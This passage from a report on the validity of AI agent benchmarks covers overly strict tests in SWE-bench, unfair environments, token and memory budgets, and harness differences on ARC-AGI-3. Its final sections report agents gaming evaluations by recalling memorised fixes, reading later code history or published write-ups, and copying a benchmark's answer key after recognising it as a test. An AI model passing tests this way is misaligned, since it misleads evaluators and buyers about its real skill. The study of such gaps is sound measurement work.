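Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many of the 500 problems have overspecified tests. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the text of each issue and its tests, and counted the tests as overspecified only if both models classified them that way. This method flagged 117 problems, or 23%. On problems that people had already classified, it caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. If those error rates hold for the whole benchmark, the correction for imperfect graders described earlier also gives about 23%.

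The true share could be lower. Aggarwal and Hu measured the 4% on unusually clear cases, which three human annotators had found flawless and at least 90% of the leading agents had solved. Their two models also had no access to the rest of the project's code, where a developer might find the convention a test relies on.

The study also shows that extrapolating from hard problems can be misleading. Of the problems that none of the top 30 leaderboard submissions solved, 85% were flagged as overspecified, compared with 5% of the problems that at least 90% of those submissions solved.

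Agents might fail these problems simply because they are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests of the flagged problems, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening a test can also let wrong patches through, so they did the same to problems that neither model had flagged, and only 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the patches rejected on the flagged problems were correct, though probably fewer than 61%.

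*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training coding agents, and required more direct evidence. It counted a test as too strict only if the auditors' agents ran it on a specific alternative fix and the test rejected that fix. The tests for 1,091 tasks, or 48%, met this criterion. One rejected alternative was enough, so the figure does not mean that agents fail half of these tasks unfairly. Still, a developer who trains an agent on these tasks will sometimes penalise it for correct work.

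These faults matter more as agents improve. In 2025, Epoch AI described SWE-bench Verified's error rate as relatively low, which was reasonable when agents also failed many sound problems. By the time of OpenAI's audit, the best score was 80.9%. If no agent could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and most of the leading agent's remaining failures could be caused by the tests.

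### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose creators had tried to avoid unfair tests. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts listed the requirements for each task and, where needed, described the interface (the names and inputs that other code relies on). This was meant to give the agent enough information without prescribing an implementation. People also checked whether the tests were relevant.

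OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July, after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the method. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one in its working environment, where they could run the tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a separate review, five software engineers looked at each of the 286 flagged tasks and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

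The audit sorted the flaws into four categories. Two of them, overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, are OpenAI's new names for the narrow and wide tests from February. The `get_annotation` test would count as overly strict, and the sympy task would count as having an underspecified prompt. Overly strict tests were the most common flaw, according to Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*.

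The third category is misleading prompts. One task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, is to turn a book's table of contents into formatted text. The instructions specify the format down to the spacing. Their examples have one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The fourth category, low-coverage tests, has the opposite effect and lets incomplete work pass. These tests were the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. *TestJack* (2026) describes another Open Library task with this flaw. Readers can attach notes to books, and the agent has to prevent notes from being lost when two records clash. But the tests for whether records survive cover readers' bookshelves instead of their notes, and bookshelves should keep their old behaviour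 according to the instructions. A patch can therefore pass without protecting the notes properly.

Some of the broken tasks raise scores, and others may reject only certain correct solutions, so the 30% is not an estimate of how often Pro rejects correct work.

OpenAI also competes on SWE-bench Pro, so it has an interest in the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that in a comparison by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, adds that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot check them.

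Other evidence still supports the main finding. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June, before OpenAI's audit, because some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged 35% of Pro's tasks as overspecified, a higher share than in SWE-bench Verified. A developer who informally audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15 to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable.

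Pro's maintainers have also changed much of it. For the second version, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a language model compared each task's instructions with its tests and the original fix, and a person reviewed what it flagged. Four combinations of model and scaffold then attempted every task, and a language model judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. Together, these checks flagged 200 tasks. After the 480 repairs and removals mentioned earlier, 642 tasks remained.

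The audits produced such different percentages partly because they counted different things:

| Audit | Tasks covered | Share | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 often-failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% | Serious flaws in tests or descriptions |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 in SWE-bench Verified | 23% | Tests that would reject some plausible correct fix |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) | Any of four flaws, including lenient tests |
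| Aggarwal and Hu | The same 731 | 35% | Tests that would reject some plausible correct fix |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | The same 731 | 66% | Tasks that the maintainers repaired or removed |

A patch that looks good to a reader but fails the tests is often wrong, so an auditor has to run it to know whether it is correct. Faros AI, which sells evaluations of coding agents, had a language model rate patches for about 100 of Pro's tasks. It examined 152 patches that failed the tests but were rated higher than the average passing patch. About 23% were valid solutions with a different design from the original, while another 47% were near misses, which often had the right idea but also a defect such as a broken import.

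### How a model can score 80.3% when 30% of tasks are broken

OpenAI reports that the best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no agent could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%.

A score of 80.3% means that the agent passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. The investigator agents' review left only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of the tasks the agent passed were broken. The engineers' review left 482, which raises that minimum to 105.

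Lenient tests account for some of these passes. The 4.1% and 9.4% correspond to about 30 and 69 tasks. Even if the agent passed all of them, at least 26 passes by the first count, or 36 by the second, would be on tasks with other flaws.

Agents can pass many of those broken tasks too. If a test accepts only one of two reasonable designs, an agent may happen to choose that one, or it may guess what the original programmers did by looking at how the project handles similar cases. On SWE-bench Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the problems that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. A few of these problems were solved by nearly every leading agent, so most agents evidently made the choice that the tests required.

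Suppose the leading agent on Pro also passed 31% of the roughly 170 tasks that the investigator agents considered broken for reasons other than lenient tests, or about 53 tasks. If it also passed all 30 tasks with lenient tests, its other 504 passes would have to come from the 531 sound tasks, a success rate of 95%. This is possible but high, since the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 88% of the problems that weren't flagged. If the agent passed only 88% of Pro's sound tasks, it would need to pass about 53% of the 170.

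Recall of published code could explain a rate that high. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of Django. In February, OpenAI thought that memorisation affected Pro less. But Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it attached a warning to the Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation.

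These explanations are enough to reconcile the two figures, but an outsider cannot tell from OpenAI's published totals how much each contributes. That would require knowing which tasks OpenAI considered broken and which of those the agent passed.

### Whether strict tests change the ranking

Aggarwal and Hu found that overspecified tests lower some agents' scores more than others, which makes the scores less useful to a buyer comparing agents. Counting the patches that passed the loosened tests would add between 33 and 60 solved problems to each of the top 30 submissions. Two agents with the same official score could therefore end up as many as 27 problems (5.4 percentage points) apart. Some of the added patches may be wrong, so the real differences could be smaller.

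*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found a more stable ranking on SWE-Milestone, a coding benchmark with 98 graded stages of work. In 25 stages, at least one test depended on a name or file location that the agent was not told and could not infer. Parts of the code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests changed some scores and reduced the advantage of agents that reproduce the original names, but the overall ranking remained stable.

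The two results are compatible because a correction can reverse a small lead without reversing a large one. A buyer should be cautious about differences of a few points, especially if the leading agent may have seen the original code. In that case, the score partly reflects how well each agent knows the names other programmers chose, which Messick would call construct-irrelevant variance.

Ding also checked four other benchmarks and found that the problem depends largely on how a benchmark is built. It affected at least a third of the tasks where the instructions came from release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none where the creators had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

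### Numbers outside the accepted range

Graders that compare numbers can be too strict as well. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. Many programs use random numbers, so two correct runs may give slightly different results, and the grader has to accept a range. If it accepts an accuracy between 84.5% and 85.0%, for example, it will reject a correct run that gives 85.1%. Kirgis and colleagues report that overly narrow ranges led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

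They also report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of tasks that METR uses to test agents, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both errors were in the grading, so changing the instructions wouldn't have helped. An evaluator who has kept the agents' answers can correct such errors by regrading. But somebody has to notice the errors first, and a low score doesn't look suspicious when people expect the tasks to be hard.

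### A solution that the benchmark's authors did not foresee

A grader can also be too strict about how an agent solves the task. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a task from the second version of τ-bench in which a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to change a flight. The airline's policy does not allow this, so the benchmark's expected response was to refuse.

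The policy did allow the customer to upgrade to a better cabin, and the ban on changing flights no longer applied after the upgrade. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore offered to upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. Anthropic considered this solution legitimate, but the attempt counted as a failure because the test's designers had not anticipated it.

An airline might well want to close this gap in its rules. Adding a sentence to the benchmark's policy that forbids changing a flight after such an upgrade would close it. If the policy stays as it is, the grader should accept both the refusal and the upgrade followed by the change.

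## A fair testing environment

Suppose an agent never repairs the login bug because the testers forgot to install a package that the website needs to start. The hidden tests correctly fail its work, but the failure is hardly evidence about its skill. Kirgis and colleagues' third requirement, a stable and "fair" testing environment, rules out such results. Under this requirement, the environment should stay the same from run to run (stability), it should give the agent what a competent person would expect to have for the task (adequacy), and the agents being compared should work under the same conditions (parity).

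Adequacy, stability and parity are separate requirements, so an environment can meet one and fail another. If a package the task requires is missing on every run and for every agent, the environment is stable and the same for all agents, but it is inadequate. If the package is missing only on days when a download server is down, the environment is unstable. If one agent's scaffold lets it install packages and another's does not, the comparison lacks parity.

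A testing environment can be stable, adequate and identical for all agents without being realistic, that is, without closely resembling the conditions of actual use. A saved copy of an online shop can have all three properties, although real shops keep changing their prices and layouts. The live shop is more realistic, but if its owners redesign it between two agents' runs, the two scores are not comparable.

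Evaluators can still test how agents cope with change if they control the changes. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) hosted seven websites themselves and ran each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once on an altered version. They altered the site's content, its stored data, its network responses or the displayed page. The alterations lowered the pass rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. On the altered sites, each agent failed nearly half of the tasks it had solved on the normal ones, though some of those failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

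### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as picking out every picture that contains a traffic light, that websites use to keep out automated programs. Kirgis and colleagues list CAPTCHAs and pop-up windows among the obstacles that hold agents back on web-navigation benchmarks, even as the agents' other abilities improve.

Whether a CAPTCHA is a fair obstacle depends on the claim being made about the agent. If the target skill is web research, meaning finding, comparing and judging information, the CAPTCHA is unfair. But if the claim is that a company can leave the agent to use the web unaided, getting past CAPTCHAs is part of the job, and an agent that gets stuck has failed. Asking what a competent person would expect does not settle the question, because people expect CAPTCHAs and usually get past them in seconds, while the puzzles exist to stop programs.

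Suppose CAPTCHAs block an agent on 30 of 100 research tasks, and it answers 63 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 90% on the tasks it could research and 63% on all 100 without help. It might not score 90% on the blocked tasks even if it could reach the pages, because sites that use CAPTCHAs may also be harder to search. To find out, the evaluator could use saved copies of the pages, or have a person solve each CAPTCHA and then let the agent continue. The second method also shows how often the agent would need help in real use.

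An evaluator who wants to test unaided use should keep the CAPTCHAs but make them consistent. Websites often show them only to visitors whose traffic looks suspicious, so an agent might see ten or none depending on the network it connects from. A self-hosted website could show every agent the same CAPTCHAs on the same pages.

### Websites that change

OSWorld has 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser, some of them on real websites. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those websites had broken 13 of the 46. Many of the graders looked for an item by its label in the page's code. If a redesign removed the label, the grader could not find the result even if the agent had done the task.

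Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. The 13 broken tasks are 28% of the 46 Chrome tasks, so 28 points is the largest loss they could have caused, and the estimate implies that the agent would have passed all of them with a working grader. The July 2025 revision has since corrected many OSWorld tasks.

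In Yin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the grader checked the data stored on the website's server, so a new page layout could mislead the agent but could not affect the grading. An agent that fails there has at least failed to cope with the new layout.

Live websites change quickly. According to Kirgis and colleagues, more than half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a popular benchmark of web search, changed in some way within a year. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark authors to freeze the environment at release, and Black and colleagues recommend replacing websites with static or simulated versions and keeping every software package at a fixed version. However, a frozen website looks less like the current web over time. Evaluators also need to undo any changes an agent makes to the environment. If the agent changes a password in the test database during one task, the next task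 starts from a different state.

An agent's score can change even if the environment stays the same, because agents vary from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run the researchers counted. Replaying a stored solution, such as the original programmers' fix for the login bug, can help distinguish a change in the environment from variation in the agent. If the fix passed in March and fails in October, the environment or the grader has probably changed, because the solution is the same.

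### Missing packages and failed tool calls

Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default scaffold lacked. The default environment was inadequate because a human security tester would expect to have these packages or be able to install them.

Kirgis and colleagues also write that tool errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks in many agent evaluations, but these failures are not necessarily unfair. A tool returns an error if the agent misspells the name of a search option, which is the agent's mistake, but the log may contain the same error message if the evaluator's instructions gave the wrong name. An agent may also recover from a tool error and fail later for another reason. Somebody has to read the logs to tell these cases apart.

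Black and colleagues require developers who submit an evaluation to the UK AI Security Institute to run it on a leading model and check the logs for tool failures. Developers must also show that a person or a model can complete at least one task, or one in each category if the tasks fall into distinct categories. This catches an environment in which nothing works, but not one in which a few tasks lack a software package they need. Black and colleagues also recommend asking an expert how people do the task, because experts often have their own tools, and an agent without them may look much less capable than it is.

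The people who test a task can also miss an obstacle. METR's 2024 guidelines for bringing out a model's full abilities describe tasks in which human testers unknowingly rely on information the agent lacks. For example, a programmer testing the login task might open the website in a browser and see which field causes the problem, while the agent can only read the code.

### How much memory an agent gets

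A competent programmer also expects a computer with enough memory, but it is less clear how much is enough. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes the company's run of Terminal-Bench 2.0 on Google Kubernetes Engine, a cloud computing service. Each agent worked in a container, a sealed-off virtual computer. Anthropic's system gave each container exactly the memory the benchmark recommends for the task and shut it down as soon as it used more, so even a momentary spike could end a run. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

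Anthropic then tested the same Claude model under six resource settings, from the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the recommended amounts to 2.1% at three times those amounts, but the model's score did not clearly change, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended amounts and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points. Fewer crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that rise. The rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test programs. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

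Extra memory, up to about three times the recommended amount, made the environment more stable without making the tasks noticeably easier. Memory beyond that changed what the tasks tested. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large collection of data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. The limit therefore affects whether the task favours agents that economise or agents that can exploit large resources. Either can be reasonable to test, but the evaluator has to say which one the task is meant to measure.

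Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container shuts down, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the limit can be three times the guaranteed amount, but that ratio may not suit other benchmarks. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic rigorously tested only its own models, but it advises readers to be sceptical of any leaderboard gap below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

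Infrastructure can also affect which tasks count. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure trouble. A model that passes 70% of 477 problems could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, so a small lead over a model tested on the full set could be reversed.

### What a score at one token budget can support

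Evaluators also limit how many tokens an agent may use. Kirgis and colleagues report that in a study by Folkerts and colleagues (2026), performance on cyberattack tasks rose log-linearly with the number of tokens, up to 50 million, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. If every tenfold increase added 10 points, for example, raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, would add 13 points. Adding another 13 would take a budget of one billion tokens, if the trend continued that far.

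McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied whether larger budgets help in other fields too. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets roughly ten to a thousand times the usual size. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, each attempt could use 5 million tokens, compared with a typical 64,000. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the scaffold summarised earlier work when the conversation grew too long. Larger budgets helped substantially on cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench, but less on some other benchmarks.

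Newer models reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore hide progress between generations. It can also misrank two agents for someone with more money to spend. Suppose one agent solves 30% of tasks with a million tokens and gains 5 percentage points from each tenfold increase, while another solves 25% and gains 15 points. The first agent leads by 5 points at one million tokens, but trails by 5 at ten million and by 15 at a hundred million.

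A score at one token budget supports the claim that the agent solves that share of the tasks within that budget. It is also reasonable evidence that the agent would do at least as well with a larger budget, although McFadyen and colleagues cite studies in which longer runs lowered performance. It does not show what the agent cannot do, or which of two agents would do better with a different budget.

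Evaluators can check the logs to see how often agents reached the token limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that one model had reached its limit of 2.5 million tokens in 19% of its failed tasks on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The other 81% ended for other reasons, so a higher limit alone would probably not have made those attempts succeed. The study also estimated scores at lower limits without rerunning the agents, by counting only the successes that had used no more tokens than the lower limit. This method takes little compute, but it cannot estimate scores above the original limit, and it assumes that an agent would not use fewer tokens if told that its limit was lower.

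Inferring the value of a larger budget from how much agents choose to use is risky. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), repeated runs of the same coding agent with the same model scored higher when they used more of their computing budget, with a correlation of 0.55. But an agent whose search is going well may keep going, so the study does not establish that the low-scoring runs would have improved if they had used more. All 95 runs that used less than a quarter of the budget still carried out the full 40 experiments they were allowed, using methods that needed less computing, so they had not given up early.

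McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against tokens and comparing models at equal token budgets. A company could then look at the budget it is willing to pay for, and a government worried about well-funded attackers could look at the high end of the curve. The evaluator also has to report whether the agent was told if each submission was correct, because this feedback mattered on some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam.

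### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Equal treatment is harder to define when developers build their models to work with different software. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. (ARC Prize uses "harness" for the software around the model, including the scaffold.) The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's private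 reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results are:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same setting, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly matters.

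OpenAI had argued for such features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because it trains its models with them and uses them in its products. OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

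ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under its conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

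If the question is whether GPT-6 Astra can learn these games, the 99.9% is better evidence than the 62.7%. Harding and Sharadin hold that a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds in at least one suitable set of conditions. The adapter helps the model reuse its own earlier work and does not tell it the rules of the games. The Next Web acknowledges that any developer can use the same features, so the objection about an assembled system matters little to a buyer. The 62.7% measures how well the model learns the games when it has to rely on its own notes. That is also a skill, but evaluators who want to test it should say that they are testing it.

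For a comparison between models, parity can mean using the same harness for all of them or the best available harness for each, and the results can be very different. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's official test, but Strands Agents reports that the same model scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and its harness may give the model more help than OpenAI's adapter does. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are about 33 points apart with the official harness and, if Strands Agents' claim is correct, practically level when each uses the harness that suits it best. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Claude Opus 5's 30.16% would suggest a lead of 70 points, which neither kind of parity supports. ARC Prize now publishes results from both of its harnesses and labels them.

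### Comparing machines with people

Equal conditions also matter when evaluators compare agents with people. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, as if surprised. Firestone argues that researchers should consider such constraints on performance before they conclude from a machine's failure that it lacks an ability people have.

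Researchers can put the machine under the limits people face, put people under the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. As an example of the second approach, image-recognition programs labelled certain meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, which seemed a bizarre error. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

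Firestone's argument about image recognition also applies to ARC-AGI-3. A human player remembers the reasoning behind earlier moves. To match the conditions OpenAI complained about, testers would have to make people forget their plans after every move and continue from a list of moves and a few notes. Matching human conditions can also count against the agent. In another test, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs while playing. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools combined, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

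The human baseline in a comparison also needs checking. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. Both can be true, because a game counts as solvable even if many people fail it. ARC Prize's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among players who completed it, so it excludes players who got stuck.

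A machine or an animal can still fail a fair test. Chimpanzees that grow up around people do not learn to speak, but this may be because their vocal tracts are unsuitable for English. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

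### Whether repairs flatter the agent

METR's guidelines distinguish spurious failures from real ones and do not recommend removing every obstacle. This avoids part of the risk of making the agent look better than it is. A spurious failure is unrelated to the underlying ability, and a small fix removes it on practically any set of tasks. For example, a fault in the scaffold might cut off the end of the instructions. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix helps on some tasks but may cause problems on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could lead to careless mistakes on other tasks.

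METR advises evaluators to correct spurious failures whenever they appear, including in the final test. They should try to reduce real failures on a separate set of practice tasks, but not correct any that remain in the final test. They can treat tradeoffs as either kind of failure. Keeping the practice tasks separate helps reveal repairs that work only on those tasks, because the agent would then do noticeably worse in the final test. METR calls this advice informed guesses and had not tested whether failures really fall into these groups.

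Some corrections that METR permits can inflate an agent's score. One is to count an attempt with a spurious failure as a success. Suppose that a missing package stops 20 of 200 attempts by an agent that succeeds in 60% of the others. Counting the 20 as failures gives a score of 54%, and counting them as successes gives 64%. Installing the package and repeating the 20 attempts should give about 60%, if those tasks are no harder than the rest. Repeating them is therefore better when feasible.

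Scores will also drift upwards if evaluators look for faults only in failed attempts. They will find missing packages but overlook accidental advantages, such as an answer the agent can access. They should examine successful attempts just as carefully.

Evaluators can check whether a repair has made the test easier, as Anthropic did with extra memory. For the login bug, an evaluator could install the missing package and then test an agent known to be bad at fixing bugs. The agent should still fail, and if it now passes, the package may contain the corrected code.

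Whether a failure is spurious also depends on the purpose of the test. METR considers a task faulty if a website detects and blocks automated visitors, which would include most CAPTCHAs. This suits METR's aim of estimating what a model could do with moderate improvements, because someone who wants to misuse the model can look for a way around the block. A company that wants an agent to use the web unaided should leave the obstacle in place. It should also test the agent on the company's own computers without first installing missing packages, though it will probably install a package if its absence turns out to be the only problem.

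## When an unplanned route to the answer counts as success

If an agent repairs the login bug by copying the original programmers' fix, the hidden tests correctly pass the repair, even though the agent took a shortcut. In *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, call this cheating. They define it as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the evaluators meant to measure and what they built, in a way that subverts the measurement.

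CAISI's *Background* to the study explains that an agent can cheat in this sense without breaking a stated rule, whether or not it should have known better. Although the word suggests blame, only the evaluator's intention matters for validity.

Kirgis and colleagues' "common-sense interpretation of the task" helps in judging unplanned routes to the answer. It means asking what the instruction said, what a competent person doing the job in the setting the test imitates would take it to allow, and which skill the agent showed. A sensible person may have no objection to what the agent did, even if it showed a different skill from the one being tested.

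### Remembering the fix

An agent that solves a SWE-bench task by remembering the fix has shown recall rather than skill at fixing bugs. This is true even though the bug reports contain no instruction to ignore what the agent learned in training, and nobody would accuse a programmer of cheating for remembering how a project once solved the same problem.

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for such memories. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get the tested model to reveal what it had memorized. One language model rated how much the tested model revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer.

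For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. In one task, which closely resembles the login bug, Django queried its database for a user even when there was no username. Given the task's ID and part of a sentence as a hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned. Gemini 3 Flash quoted from another task's problem description and fix when given only that task's ID.

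OpenAI published examples but did not report a rate. A model that can recite a fix under questioning may also have worked it out independently during the test, so we cannot determine from these results how many passes came from memory, though they make it unsafe to assume that few did.

### Finding the fix in the repository or online

Programmers often search a project's history, and an agent with the same job can reasonably do so too. But the history in a benchmark may include changes made after the bug report. CAISI points out that a programmer fixing a bug in real life could not look ahead to somebody else's fix. So a sensible person would take the instruction to fix the bug as allowing the earlier history and excluding the later history, even if it mentions neither.

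Some runs fall between solving the task unaided and copying the solution. In one of CAISI's evaluations, Claude Opus 4 searched the code's history and found a later change to the tests for the bug it was fixing. CAISI found no run in which the model read the original fix. Opus 4 didn't copy the solution, but it had a hint that a programmer at the time would not have had.

CAISI had also given its agents internet access so that they could install packages. In two runs, OpenAI's o3 used it to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to fix. Whether this is acceptable depends on the skill being tested. If a company's website fails because of a bug in a public package, a good programmer checks whether a newer version has already fixed it, so looking up the fix is part of the skill. This no longer applies if the claim is that the agent can repair faults that nobody has repaired before.

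The hacking puzzles in Cybench are a clearer case. They come from past competitions, and many entrants later published their solutions. CAISI found that GPT-5 had passed with the help of such write-ups three times and o3 once. The original entrants had no write-ups to consult, and neither does someone attacking a system that nobody has broken into yet. But CAISI had not told the agents that they couldn't look up solutions.

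Hamin and Edelman found that successes in which the model looked up the answer made up 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. People confirmed each reported case, but the automated search may have missed others, so these figures are lower bounds. The models tested were also much older than today's.

### When the task is to search the web

BrowseComp asks agents to find facts that are hard to locate online. An agent that finds the benchmark's own answers on a website has followed the literal instruction, but most people would expect a researcher to use sources about the subject. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents in similar tests that wrote in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" and then copied its answers. These agents were good at finding an answer key, which would not exist for a customer's question.

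In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after improving its software for detecting leaks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the software flagged 11 answers from a version in which several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

For the single-agent version, the software flagged 3 further answers. Anthropic marked them as incorrect without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent score fell by the same amount, although Anthropic had treated its flagged answers differently. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of those as incorrect, the multi-agent score would have been about 85.9%. If reruns had gone as well for the single agent as for the multi-agent version, the single agent would probably have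 lost one answer instead of three.

These differences are too small to matter to most users, but leaks can have a larger effect. CAISI reports that when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

### Copying a number instead of computing it

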